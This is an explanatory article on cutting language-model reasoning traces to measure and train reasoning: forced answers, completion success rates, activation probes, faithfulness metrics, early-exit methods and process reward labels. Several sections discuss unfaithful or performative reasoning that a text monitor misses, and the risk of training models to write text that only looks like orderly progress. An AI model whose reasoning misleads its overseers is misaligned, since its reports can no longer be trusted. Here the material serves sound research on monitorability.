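# Training models on counterfactual truncations of their own reasoning traces

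## Cutting a reasoning trace and asking what would have happened

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. This working is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and on hard competition mathematics it can run to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers sometimes delete everything after a chosen point in a finished trace and see what the model does with what remains, the cut trace. They may make the model answer immediately, or let it continue reasoning from the cut and measure how often it reaches the right answer. This is counterfactual because the original trace went on differently. Researchers first used the method to study models, and they now also use it to produce training data.

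### What an outcome reward leaves out

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek's widely copied recipe for training reasoning models. The model writes its reasoning between a pair of tags and its answer after them. For R1-Zero, the version trained only with reinforcement learning, a rule-based reward checks only whether the final answer is correct and the tags are in place. DeepSeek deliberately left the reasoning itself unconstrained because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. A reward that depends only on the final answer is called an outcome reward.

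The learning algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the model samples a group of outputs, and each output receives a reward r. Every token in an output gets the same advantage, A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable, within limits on how far one update can go. For example, if right answers receive 1 and wrong ones 0, and 4 of 16 outputs are right, each right output has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no training signal.

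The problem is that every token gets the same credit. Suppose a model spends 10,000 tokens on a dead end, backs out, finds the right substitution and reaches the answer. The dead end gets the same +1.7 as the substitution. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) points out that a pivotal deduction and stylistic filler receive the same advantage. Averaging over many samples corrects some of this, because helpful steps appear more often in successful outputs. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) also grants that equal credit is a crude approximation that works for shorter outputs. But DeepSeek-R1's outputs on AIME 2025 are long, averaging about 23,000 tokens according to the same survey.

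Reward can also rise while the trace has very little effect on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 tasks with an outcome reward. They cut its traces at successive tokens and measured how far the probability of the final answer differed from its value after the full trace. On 19 of the tasks, the answer came to depend less on the trace during training. On some tasks, the trace after training had little effect on the answer and was too vague for a second model to recover the answer from it. For those tasks, training the model to answer without a trace worked about as well or better.

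One remedy is a process reward model, a second model that scores the steps of a solution as well as, or instead of, its final answer. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) lists human labels and automatic estimates of a step's value as two sources of the step scores used to train such a model. Cutting traces is a way to make the automatic estimates.

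### Three things to do at a cut point

To force an answer, researchers end the model's reasoning themselves. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) append the marker that ends the reasoning, then the opening words of an answer, and the model completes this forced answer. Repeating this at successive cut points gives a forced-answer curve, the share of forced answers that are correct at each point. Some researchers instead plot the share that match the model's eventual answer. If a trace ends in a mistake, the two curves can differ, because matches can rise while correct answers stay rare.

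A model may keep calculating after the cue, so *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) allows a 16-token answer at each intermediate cut and excludes replies that resume the reasoning. The wording of the cue might matter too. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) insert a sentence saying that there is now enough information for a final answer, though the model did not generate that claim itself.

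The second operation is to let the model continue from the cut trace. The experimenter samples K fresh continuations, each run through to the end (a completion, or rollout). The completion success rate is the share of completions that end in the correct answer. It estimates what reinforcement learning calls the value of the cut trace, V = E[Y | s], where s is the question plus the text so far and Y is 1 for a correct ending and 0 otherwise. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) mostly used 8 completions per cut, and 16 for some. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) used 50. At a true success rate of one half, the standard error is about 0.18 with 8 completions and 0.07 with 50. Sampling completions at every cut takes a lot of compute, since a long trace can have hundreds of places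 to cut.

Feeding the text of a cut trace back into a model does not restore the model's exact state at the cut, which includes its stored intermediate results and its random-number sampler. Zhang warns that this difference can add noise to estimates of credit. The survey recommends repeating nominally identical branches to measure that noise.

The remaining option, an activation probe, produces no text. It is a small classifier that reads information from the model's internal activations at the cut. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) built probes to predict the model's final answer from randomly cut traces. A simple probe on a single token's activations did little better than chance, while one that pooled activations across the trace worked. They compared the pooled probe with forced answers and with a monitor, a second model that reads only the text and judges whether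 the text has reached an answer yet. Other probes predict correctness. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports that activations partway through a chunk of reasoning predict whether the next intermediate answer will be right, and do so more accurately the closer that answer is. A probe takes little compute to run after training, but its weakness is that it will pick up anything that predicts its label.

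### From measurement to training signal

Researchers can use any of these results to label the cut trace, then train a probe or a process reward model that reads the text to predict the label. Subhnil and colleagues, for example, trained probes on completion success rates. Labels from forced answers work the same way, and an activation probe's output can serve as the label when generating completions would take too much compute.

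The result can also become a reward for the model that wrote the trace. Han and colleagues cut the model's own traces at several points during reinforcement learning, force an answer at each, and include the shortened outputs in the training objective alongside the full ones. Correct outputs receive a bonus that shrinks with length. A different design would reward each step by how much it changed the success rate of completions, so that the dead end and the substitution no longer share one advantage. Probes can also supply rewards. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) builds a linear reward model from activations, though it uses that model to pick the best of several samples.

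The third use is as a target for the model to imitate. Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, give a frozen copy of a model its full trace and record the probabilities it assigns to the answer tokens. The trainable copy sees the same trace cut off at a random point and learns to match those probabilities. The target could also be a successful completion, or a sentence reporting the measured success rate or a probe's reading.

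Training a separate reader on labels doesn't change the model that wrote the trace, but training that model with rewards or imitation targets does, and the measurement then becomes less independent. After training like Silvestri and Cetin's, forced answers should be correct earlier in the trace because that was the objective. An early rise in such a model's forced-answer curve is therefore weaker evidence about how it reasons than the same rise in a model without this training.

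### One trace, two curves

In a hypothetical example, a model's reasoning trace for a geometry problem has five cut points. The model has chosen a method by the third cut, does the decisive calculation between the third and fourth, and checks its work after the fourth. At each cut, an experimenter collects 100 forced answers and 100 completions and counts how many of each are correct.

| Cut point | Forced answers correct | Completion success rate |
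|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

At the first cut, the model gives the right answer 10 times in 100 if it has to answer immediately (the forced-answer curve) and 60 times in 100 if it may continue (the completion success rate). The gap of 0.50 is how much the remaining reasoning improves the model's chance of being right. It stays at 0.50 up to the third cut and nearly disappears by the fourth, because the model has written out the calculation by then.

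*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) explains why the curves separate. The answer may depend on a sentence that the model reliably writes, but only late in the trace. Forced answers will then be poor at every cut before that sentence, however well the earlier steps have prepared for it. Completions avoid this problem because the model can still write the sentence.

So the step that matters most can depend on which measure is used. In the invented trace, the forced-answer curve rises most, by 0.60, at the decisive calculation. The completion success rate rises by only 0.12 there. Its largest rise, 0.15, comes just before, when the model settles on its method. Bogdan and colleagues found a similar split in real traces. Calculations changed forced answers most, while sentences that made plans or expressed doubt, including backtracking, had the larger effect on completions. A step can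 also be necessary even if it adds little to the completion success rate. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a strong model will evaluate correctly wherever the trace is cut. Working out one part of the expression adds nothing to the success rate, though the answer depends on it.

The forced-answer curve need not be the lower of the two. Han and colleagues found that cutting a trace turned some wrong final answers into right ones, which suggests that a model would do better to stop early on some problems. Only experiments can show how early forced answers settle in real models. Datta and colleagues found that one small model's forced answer changed at all on only 32% of queries, which suggests that the slow climb in this example is far from universal.

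### Legible, faithful, honest

The example also shows that asking a model how it is getting on is ambiguous. Suppose that at the first cut it writes "I'm about 60% likely to solve this." That forecast is well calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches the actual success rate. But "I've more or less got it" would be false at the same point. Training has to establish whether a progress report describes the model's chance of eventually solving the problem or how much of the solution it already has.

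A trace can read well without showing how the model reached its answer. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores legibility from 0 to 4, and a trace can get full marks if a person can follow it, even if it is confused or uninformative about the model's output. Faithfulness is how far the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a trace as faithful when the question influences the answer only through the written reasoning.

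Du and colleagues give an example of two similar sentences that had different effects. In one geometry trace, the model wondered whether it had made an error in the problem setup, and later whether the error lay in the coordinates of point A. The earlier sentence did not change the model's chance of reaching its correct final answer, while the later one raised it from about 52% to about 94%. A reader couldn't have told from the text which of the two mattered. The earlier sentence's lack of effect doesn't prove it was unfaithful, since the model may have checked the setup and found no error.

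Performative reasoning is text that reads as deliberation after the model has already settled on its answer. Boppana and colleagues found it often on easy recall questions, where probes could decode the final answer well before the monitor could find it in the text, and much less on hard science questions. In the invented trace, the place to look for it would be after the fourth cut. But a rate of 0.90 there doesn't establish that the model has settled, and *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* therefore distinguishes having the correct answer available from holding it at every later cut. The checking at the end also raised the rate for forced answers from 0.90 to 0.95, so it wasn't entirely performative.

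Honest self-assessment requires more than calibration. The model's signals of progress or confidence must track the state that determines its answer, including under tests it was not trained on. A report can be accurate without doing this, just as a student who knows that the last exam question is always hard can predict her mark on it without looking at her working. Models have similar cues available. Subhnil and colleagues' probe for correctness scored 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but a classifier using only eleven features of the text, such as sentence counts and the frequency of backtracking, scored 0.78 on one model and 0.77 on the other. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) shows that a simple probe can recover the position in the trace from activations, though less well when traces are long. Position alone would support a plausible progress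 bar. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) finds that early in the reasoning, activations add little predictive information beyond question difficulty when comparing across questions. They do still separate right from wrong answers to the same question, so a report could draw on information more specific than difficulty.

Suppose the model has learned to write 60%, 65%, 80%, 92% and 95% at the five cuts in the invented trace, exactly matching the actual success rates. It then attempts the same problem again and makes a sign error before the third cut, so that only 20% of completions from there succeed. If it reports a lower figure at that cut, it is using something about this attempt, but if it writes 80% again, it was relying on the difficulty of the question and how far into the trace the cut comes. The question for each method is whether training on cut traces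 teaches the model to assess its own progress honestly or merely to write text that looks like orderly progress.

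## What forced early answers measure

Researchers first forced early answers to test whether written reasoning is faithful. If a model gives the same answer after someone deletes most of its reasoning, that suggests it didn't use the deleted part to reach the answer, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Training methods that take their labels and rewards from the same measurement have the same weaknesses.

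### From a finished trace to one number

The experimenter splits a finished trace into n steps, usually sentences, and forces an answer from each of n + 1 versions, from no reasoning to the full trace. Tests of faithfulness use a forced-answer curve that shows how often the forced answer at each cut matches the final answer across many questions, so they require no answer key.

Bogdan and colleagues sampled 100 answers at every sentence of a reasoning trace, so they could see how the distribution of answers shifted. Other experiments take only the most probable answer, which requires less compute but doesn't distinguish a near-tie from a clear preference.

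The usual summary of the curve is the area above it. If c(t) is the share of forced answers that match the final one when the model sees a fraction t of its trace, then

area over the curve = 1 − ∫₀¹ c(t) dt.

*CASE* (2026), which trains models to reason more faithfully, uses this area as its early-answering score. A larger area means the model is less able to answer early. Suppose agreement is 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 at five evenly spaced cuts. If the points are joined with straight lines, the area over the curve is about 0.43. If agreement is instead 0.9, 0.95, 0.95, 1.0 and 1.0, the area is about 0.04. Because agreement is averaged over questions, different patterns can give the same area. The area is 0.5 if half the questions match from the start and the other half only at the very end, and it is also 0.5 if every question starts matching at the midpoint.

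Another version replaces matches with probabilities. *LIFT* (2025) gives the formula for step i of a trace r, with question q and answer a:

s_i = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r_1, …, r_(i−1)).

The score s_i is how much log-probability the answer loses when step i and everything after it are removed. If the probability of the answer is 0.50 at the cut and 0.95 after the full trace, s_i is about 0.64. Counting how often the early answer matches the final one could miss that change, since an answer with a probability of 0.50 may already be the model's top choice. The score measures the effect of removing all the deleted steps together, so a high s_i doesn't mean that step i itself had any effect.

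### The inference to after-the-fact reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran the experiment that later work builds on. They tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tasks. The study predates reasoning models, and its traces were very short by current standards, averaging four sentences. The team sampled 100 traces per question, cut each one after every sentence, and recorded the model's probability for each answer letter.

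| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 88 | 90 |
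| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96 | 96 |

The trace changed the model's answer least often on three science tasks, less than 10% of the time, and most often on AQuA, more than 60% of the time. Lanham and colleagues argued that if further steps no longer change the answer, the model produced them after the conclusion was inevitable, which they called post-hoc reasoning. Such reasoning can still correctly describe how the model got its answer, and reasoning that changes the answer can still be misleading, so they claimed only that post-hoc reasoning has more ways of being unfaithful. They also acknowledged that they had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning and check these claims against it.

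A large area doesn't mean the reasoning helped. LogiQA has the second-largest area in the table, yet reasoning raised its accuracy by only about one point. On HellaSwag, reasoning lowered accuracy by almost five points.

To check the truncation results, Lanham and colleagues also inserted a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, let the model continue from there and checked whether the final answer changed. This test ranked the tasks in almost the same order. They then compared models of different sizes. To save compute, they looked only at each model's answers with no reasoning and with all of it. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. They concluded that larger and more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

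Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), a largely overlapping team, tried to raise the score by changing how the model reasons. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, they had a model split each question into subquestions, answer each one in a separate context, and then answer the original question from the collected results. The area over the curve rose from 10.8% for ordinary reasoning to 20.5%, while accuracy fell from 86.0% to 81.8%.

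They also tried a milder version, in which the model wrote the subquestions and their answers in a single context. The model scored 11.7 on the truncation test, hardly better than with ordinary reasoning, but inserted mistakes changed 28.7% of its answers, compared with 9.6% for ordinary reasoning. This may be because truncation tests whether the model needs the text, while an inserted mistake tests whether it uses the text. For example, one of their questions asks whether the bands The Shins and Paramore formed in that order. A model that remembers both dates doesn't need the sentence that gives one of them, but it might still follow that sentence if it gave the wrong year.

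### Disguised accuracy

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the model-size experiment on three families of open models. Like the original experiment, theirs compared only answers given with no reasoning and with all of it, so the results don't show the effect of partial reasoning. The Llama 2 models followed the trend that Lanham and colleagues had reported, with larger models changing their answers less. But some very small models also looked unfaithful, because a model that can't do the task may favor one letter and often pick it with or without reasoning.

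To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divided the agreement rate by how often a model answering without reasoning picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. The corrected unfaithfulness score correlated strongly with accuracy across models and tasks, with an R² of 0.74, compared with 0.025 before the correction. Taken at face value, the corrected measure implies that a model automatically becomes less faithful on a task as it gets better at it. The researchers considered this too reductive and advised against using the measure to assess faithfulness.

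The 0.74 may overstate the correlation between accuracy and unfaithfulness, because some of it probably comes from the correction itself. A model that knows the right option will choose it under its new letter after the shuffle, so it repeats its old letter only by chance. The divisor is therefore small for accurate models and large for models with a favorite letter, and dividing by it raises the unfaithfulness scores of the accurate ones.

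The objection holds without that number, because accuracy alone guarantees some of the agreement. On ARC Easy, the model in the 2023 experiment was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, so the two answers must match in at least 92% of cases, whatever the traces contain. On ARC Challenge the minimum is 78%. On AQuA, where the model was right 28% of the time without reasoning and 43% with it, there is no minimum. So when Lanham and colleagues ranked tasks by area, they were partly ranking them by how well the model could do them without reasoning. A model that can answer unaided doesn't need its trace, so the measurement isn't wrong, but whether the model needed the trace is a separate question from whether the trace describes what it did.

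Early answering also did poorly in later comparisons with labeled traces. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) has faithfulness labels for individual traces and measures how well various tests reproduce them, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect. On logic questions, early answering scored −10.7 and −14.6 for two small open models, 2.3 for GPT-4o and 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its highest score was 38.8, for Gemini on another dataset.

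*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) finds that knowing an answer is wrong identifies unfaithful traces better than any of the metrics it tests, scoring 0.696 where 0.5 is chance. One of those metrics measures how much the distribution of forced answers changes from one cut to the next. A larger change is supposed to mean that the answer depends more on the reasoning, and so that the trace is more faithful. But this metric scored 0.374, which means traces with larger changes tended to be labeled unfaithful. Difficulty might explain this, since a hard question can produce both an unstable answer and a muddled trace. The labels are also judgments, and imperfect like the metric, so the poor match between them is not necessarily a failure of truncation alone.

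### When answers settle

Reasoning models write far longer traces, so researchers can measure where in the trace the answer stops changing. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, cut traces after every sentence, forced an answer at each cut, and looked for the earliest point from which that answer stayed the same to the end. They report that models typically converge after 60% of the steps on mathematics. For one 32-billion-parameter model, the most common convergence point was near 80% on two mathematics benchmarks, 90% on harder mathematics and graduate-level science, and close to zero on factual questions. A typical value of 60% is compatible with a peak near 80% if enough of the easier problems converge early.

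Other researchers define settling differently. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) counts the model as settled at the first forced answer that matches its final one, even if the model later changes its answer and then returns to it. *Concise-9B* (2026) also requires every later forced answer to match, but checks only about every 2,000 tokens. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, look for the sentence that causes the largest single rise in the model's confidence in its answer.

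| Work | The answer has settled when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Wang | the forced answer stops changing | about 60% through the steps, in mathematics |
| Datta and colleagues | the forced answer stops changing | about 760 tokens still to come |
| *Stop When Reasoning Converges* | a forced answer first matches the final one | 41–52% of tokens still to come |
| *Concise-9B* | all later forced answers match | 65–67% still to come if the final answer is right, 59% if it is wrong |
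| Scalena and colleagues | confidence makes its largest jump | 13–23% through the tokens for Gemma 4, 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b |

All of these leave much text after the settling point, but the figures aren't directly comparable. On multiple-choice and numeric questions, Datta and colleagues found that the forced answer changed and soon changed back about three times per trace. The first forced answer to match the final one may therefore do so by chance, especially with four options. To filter out these brief flips, Datta and colleagues accept a new answer only after it has lasted several steps. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace where the model was already right with no reasoning, or where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This guaranteed that confidence rose in the remaining traces, but not that the rise was concentrated in a few sentences. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest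 one-sentence jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

These settling points can also be identified only in hindsight. Liu and Wang tried stopping a model as soon as it had given the same forced answer ten times in a row. This raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on factual questions from 35.0% to 38.4%, but lowered its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 73.3% to 13.3%. An unchanged answer can mean that the model has finished, but early in a hard problem it can also mean that the model has made no progress and keeps repeating its first guess.

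### Checking looks the same as padding

A model may write another thousand tokens after its answer has settled. Datta and colleagues describe such text as possible "post-decision explanation", and some of it surely is. Much of it also looks like checking. *TRACES* (2026) sorts reasoning steps by type and finds that once a model has reached the correct answer, it shifts from constructing an answer to evaluating it.

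*First Try Matters* (2025) examines what eight models do after writing a first candidate answer and finds that they mostly confirm it. The share of these reflections that correct a wrong answer is mostly below 2%. Oddly, the models reflect more on easy problems than on difficult ones.

When a model checks its work and the check passes, the answer stays the same whether or not the model would have acted on a failed check. Truncating the trace therefore can't show whether the model would have acted on a failure. Testing this requires inserting an error earlier in the trace and generating a new continuation from there to see whether the model catches it.

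Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning traces on competition problems and then forced an answer. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to the settling point and removed the rest of the trace, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs. When they changed 20% of the numbers only after that point, it kept the answer in 95%. Changing half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, even with the earlier reasoning intact. The later text therefore had some influence, although they call it epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. Because the model had to answer immediately, the experiment didn't test whether it would have noticed a mistake and gone back.

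### What the interruption adds

A wrong forced answer is even harder to interpret. Models learn to answer after finishing their reasoning, so stopping them in the middle of an argument puts them in an unfamiliar position. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, cut traces at points between 10% and 90% of their length. Accuracy mostly rose with later cuts, but models interrupted early often continued reasoning inside the answer, which could grow to ten times its usual length. If researchers allow this, they measure the effect of the new reasoning as well as the cut trace, but if they prevent it by requiring a fixed answer format, they may get a worse answer than the model's progress would justify.

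Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, treat the forced answer as the one a user would get at a deadline. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on a set of exam questions was 50.4% with no reasoning, 60.0% at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048 and 76.6% at 8,192, which was almost the same as with full traces. If a trace finished before the deadline, they scored its own final answer. Including finished traces matters because those still running at a late deadline are mostly from hard questions, and averaging over those alone would make long reasoning look useless.

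They also checked that the forced answers used the content of the trace. When they substituted reasoning from a different question, cut to the same length, accuracy fell by about 18 points, so the interrupted model isn't just guessing. They still say that forced answers "measure which answer is available, not when the model decided". The request for an answer may itself prompt the model to combine what it has so far, which it may not have done before.

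A poor forced answer partway through a long trace may be very weak evidence of whether the reasoning is going well. Carlon and colleagues ran gpt-oss models at low or medium effort until they finished, and stopped high-effort runs on the same questions at the same length. The finished runs were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. At 512 tokens, most of this advantage came from lower-effort runs finishing sooner. High-effort runs could reach higher accuracy if allowed to finish.

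A forced answer that matches the final one is fairly good evidence that the information needed for that answer was already available when the reasoning was cut off. A mismatch is much weaker evidence that the information was missing. Activation probes and monitors, which don't interrupt the model, offer some independent evidence about when it settled on an answer.

### Early exit, and two kinds of agreement

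Forced answers became common because stopping a model once it has its answer saves money. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the general method as having four parts: a rule for when to check, a test of whether the reasoning so far is sufficient, a threshold for stopping, and the text that ends the reasoning.

The best-known early version is DEER, from *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025). DEER requires no training. Whenever the model is about to write a word such as "Wait", the system prompts it for a trial answer instead. The system then averages the probability of the most likely token at each position in that answer. If the average exceeds a threshold, the model stops reasoning and writes its conclusion. Otherwise, the system discards the trial answer and the model resumes reasoning where it left off.

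On four benchmarks, DEER shortened traces by 31% to 43% on average and raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. I am cautious about the accuracy gains.

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 32-billion-parameter model's gain from 56.7% to 63.3% amounts to two problems. Liu and Wang measured 73.3% for the same model on the same problems, with traces almost 50% longer. A length limit may have cut off some of the ordinary runs in the DEER comparison. If so, part of DEER's gain came from finishing within the limit. DEER's threshold also relies on the model's confidence, and Carlon and colleagues found that when an early answer is wrong, the model often still assigns a high probability to the option it chose.

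To motivate the method, Yang and colleagues reported that at least one early cut gave the correct answer on about 75% of the competition problems they examined. On a few of these problems, the full trace did not. This figure uses an answer key to pick the best of several cuts, so it is an upper limit on what a stopping rule could achieve. It also measures agreement with the correct answer, while most of the convergence figures measure agreement with the model's own final answer.

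In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use forced answers to label each truncated trace separately for correctness and for consistency with the answer the model gives at its full budget. They train small activation probes to predict each label, without training the language model itself, and stop the model when a probe's output passes a calibrated threshold. The method cut reasoning by up to 60% on data similar to the probes' training data and by up to 20% on other benchmarks.

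They point out that correctness labels require an answer key, and that a model may never solve some problems, however long it reasons. Consistency labels avoid both difficulties. *Settle* (2026), which trains the model itself to stop, similarly has it wait for a settled answer instead of the first correct one. This is reasonable for saving compute, because stopping at a wrong answer loses nothing if the model was never going to fix it. But wrong answers often settle early too, as the figures from *Concise-9B* show, so a signal trained on consistency can be high when the model is stably wrong. Reading that signal as the model's confidence in being right will be misleading on those problems.

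## Labelling steps by completing a cut trace many times

A completion lets the model finish its reasoning, unlike a forced answer. Completions need an answer key and far more compute, but researchers often use them to label the steps that process reward models learn from. Most of this work uses solutions of fewer than 20 steps, so its numbers may not apply to traces with hundreds of places to cut.

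### From annotators to completions

Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023 trained the first process reward models on people's judgments of individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems. Lightman's team had annotators label steps as good, neutral or bad, and researchers still check automatic labels against the resulting dataset, PRM800K. On grade-school word problems, Uesato's team found that training on step labels worked about as well as training an outcome reward model, which is trained only to predict whether the final answer is right. On competition problems, Lightman's team found a clear advantage for step labels, but it is expensive to hire people who can check competition mathematics line by line.

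Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with completions. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label step i of a solution, they cut the solution after that step and have a model called the completer write N completions. They then compare the final answers a_1, …, a_N with the known answer a*, which gives two possible labels:

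soft label = (number of completions with a_j = a*) / N

hard label = 1 if at least one a_j = a*, otherwise 0.

A step's soft label is the fraction of its completions that reach the correct answer, and its hard label records only whether any of them did. A process reward model is then trained to predict the labels for every step from the problem and the text so far. The trained model can score a new solution without completions or an answer key.

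With N = 8, Wang and colleagues labeled about 440,000 solutions, four times as many as in PRM800K. They trained a model on these labels and used it to choose among finished solutions, scoring each by its weakest step, and to reward every step during reinforcement learning. Rewarding every step raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. With an outcome reward model instead, accuracy reached 81.8% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH.

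The reward model became less useful as the model generating the solutions improved. Before reinforcement learning, choosing among 256 solutions by their step scores gave 37.3% accuracy on a sample of MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. Afterwards, choosing by step scores gave 41.1%, compared with 42.3% for the vote. Wang and colleagues think the original reward model was too weak to supervise the stronger model.

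### The arithmetic of eight completions

If the true success rate is p, the soft label has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). With p = 0.5 and N = 8, the standard error is 0.18, and 29% of labels will be at most 0.25 or at least 0.75.

The hard label, by contrast, depends heavily on N, the number of completions the experimenter samples, because it marks a step as good with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

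| True success rate | Marked good, N = 4 | Marked good, N = 8 | Marked good, N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | 8% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 34% | 81% |
| 0.20 | 59% | 83% | over 99% |
| 0.50 | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

With eight completions, the hard label will still count a step as good 83% of the time even if the model fails from that step four times out of five. Sampling more completions makes the soft label more precise but the hard label more lenient, because any step with some chance of success will eventually produce a correct completion.

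Wang and colleagues saw this when they labeled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions and became less accurate with more, a decline they attribute to false positives. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as the number of completions grew. Even so, process reward models trained on hard and soft labels performed about equally well in the paper's experiments.

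### Searching for the first mistake

At eight completions per step, labeling every step of a 16-step solution takes 128 completions. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a binary search to find the first mistake, which would reduce this to about 32. The method relies on a suggestion from Lightman's team that labels up to the first mistake are enough to train a process reward model.

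The search cuts a wrong solution in the middle and samples eight completions of the first half. If at least one succeeds, it treats the first half as sound and looks for the mistake in the second half. If all eight fail, it looks in the first half. It keeps halving the suspect portion until only one step remains.

One wrong decision can permanently misdirect this search. If the first half contains a mistake but the completer reaches the right answer even once, the search moves on and marks a later step as the mistake. The search can also easily mark a correct step as wrong. If the first half is sound but the rest of the problem is so hard that only 5% of completions succeed, all eight will fail about two times in three. To reduce both errors, Luo and colleagues dropped questions that were too easy or too hard for the model.

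The algorithm also saves the completions as branches of a tree and starts new searches from them. It gives priority to completions that reach a wrong answer from a cut where most others succeed, since these contain mistakes that the model can usually avoid. With the same compute, the tree search produced 15 million labels and the step-by-step method produced 200,000.

Most of the improvement that Luo and colleagues report for Gemini Pro on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, came from majority voting. Accuracy rose from 51% to 69.4%, but a plain majority vote over 64 solutions already reached 67.2%. Weighting the votes with their process reward model added the other 2.2 points. Weighting them with a model trained on PRM800K gave 67.6%.

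### Rewarding the change in success rate

The success rate after a step depends on both the step itself and how promising the partial solution already was. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two partial solutions. A step in the more promising one lowers its success rate by 0.05, while a step in the other raises its rate by 0.20. A search that keeps the partial solutions with the highest success rates will keep the harmful step and may discard the helpful one.

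They propose rewarding the change instead:

A_μ(step h) = Q_μ(after step h) − Q_μ(after step h − 1).

Here Q_μ is the completion success rate when a separate model μ, called the prover, writes the completions. A process advantage verifier is a model trained to predict this change. During reinforcement learning, the effective reward for a step is Q_π + αA_μ, where Q_π is the success rate of the model being trained and α weights the progress term A_μ.

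The prover has to differ from the model being trained. Standard reinforcement learning already credits a step by how much it changes the model's own chance of success, so adding that quantity again would produce the same update as an outcome reward alone. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it can solve the problem after almost any step, even one that only restates the question, so the measured change is nearly always zero. A very weak prover fails after every step, so the change is again nearly always zero. Useful provers succeed after the model's good steps and fail after its bad ones, and some of them are weaker than the model being trained.

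Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters trained by reinforcement learning with these rewards were over 6% more accurate than those trained with an outcome reward model, and needed five to six times fewer samples. Setlur and colleagues say that earlier automatic step rewards had improved on outcome reward models by only 1–2%.

The changes in success rate over a whole trace add up to the final rate minus the initial one. If the rates are exact, a model therefore can't raise its total by splitting one advance into five steps or by adding filler that only looks like progress.

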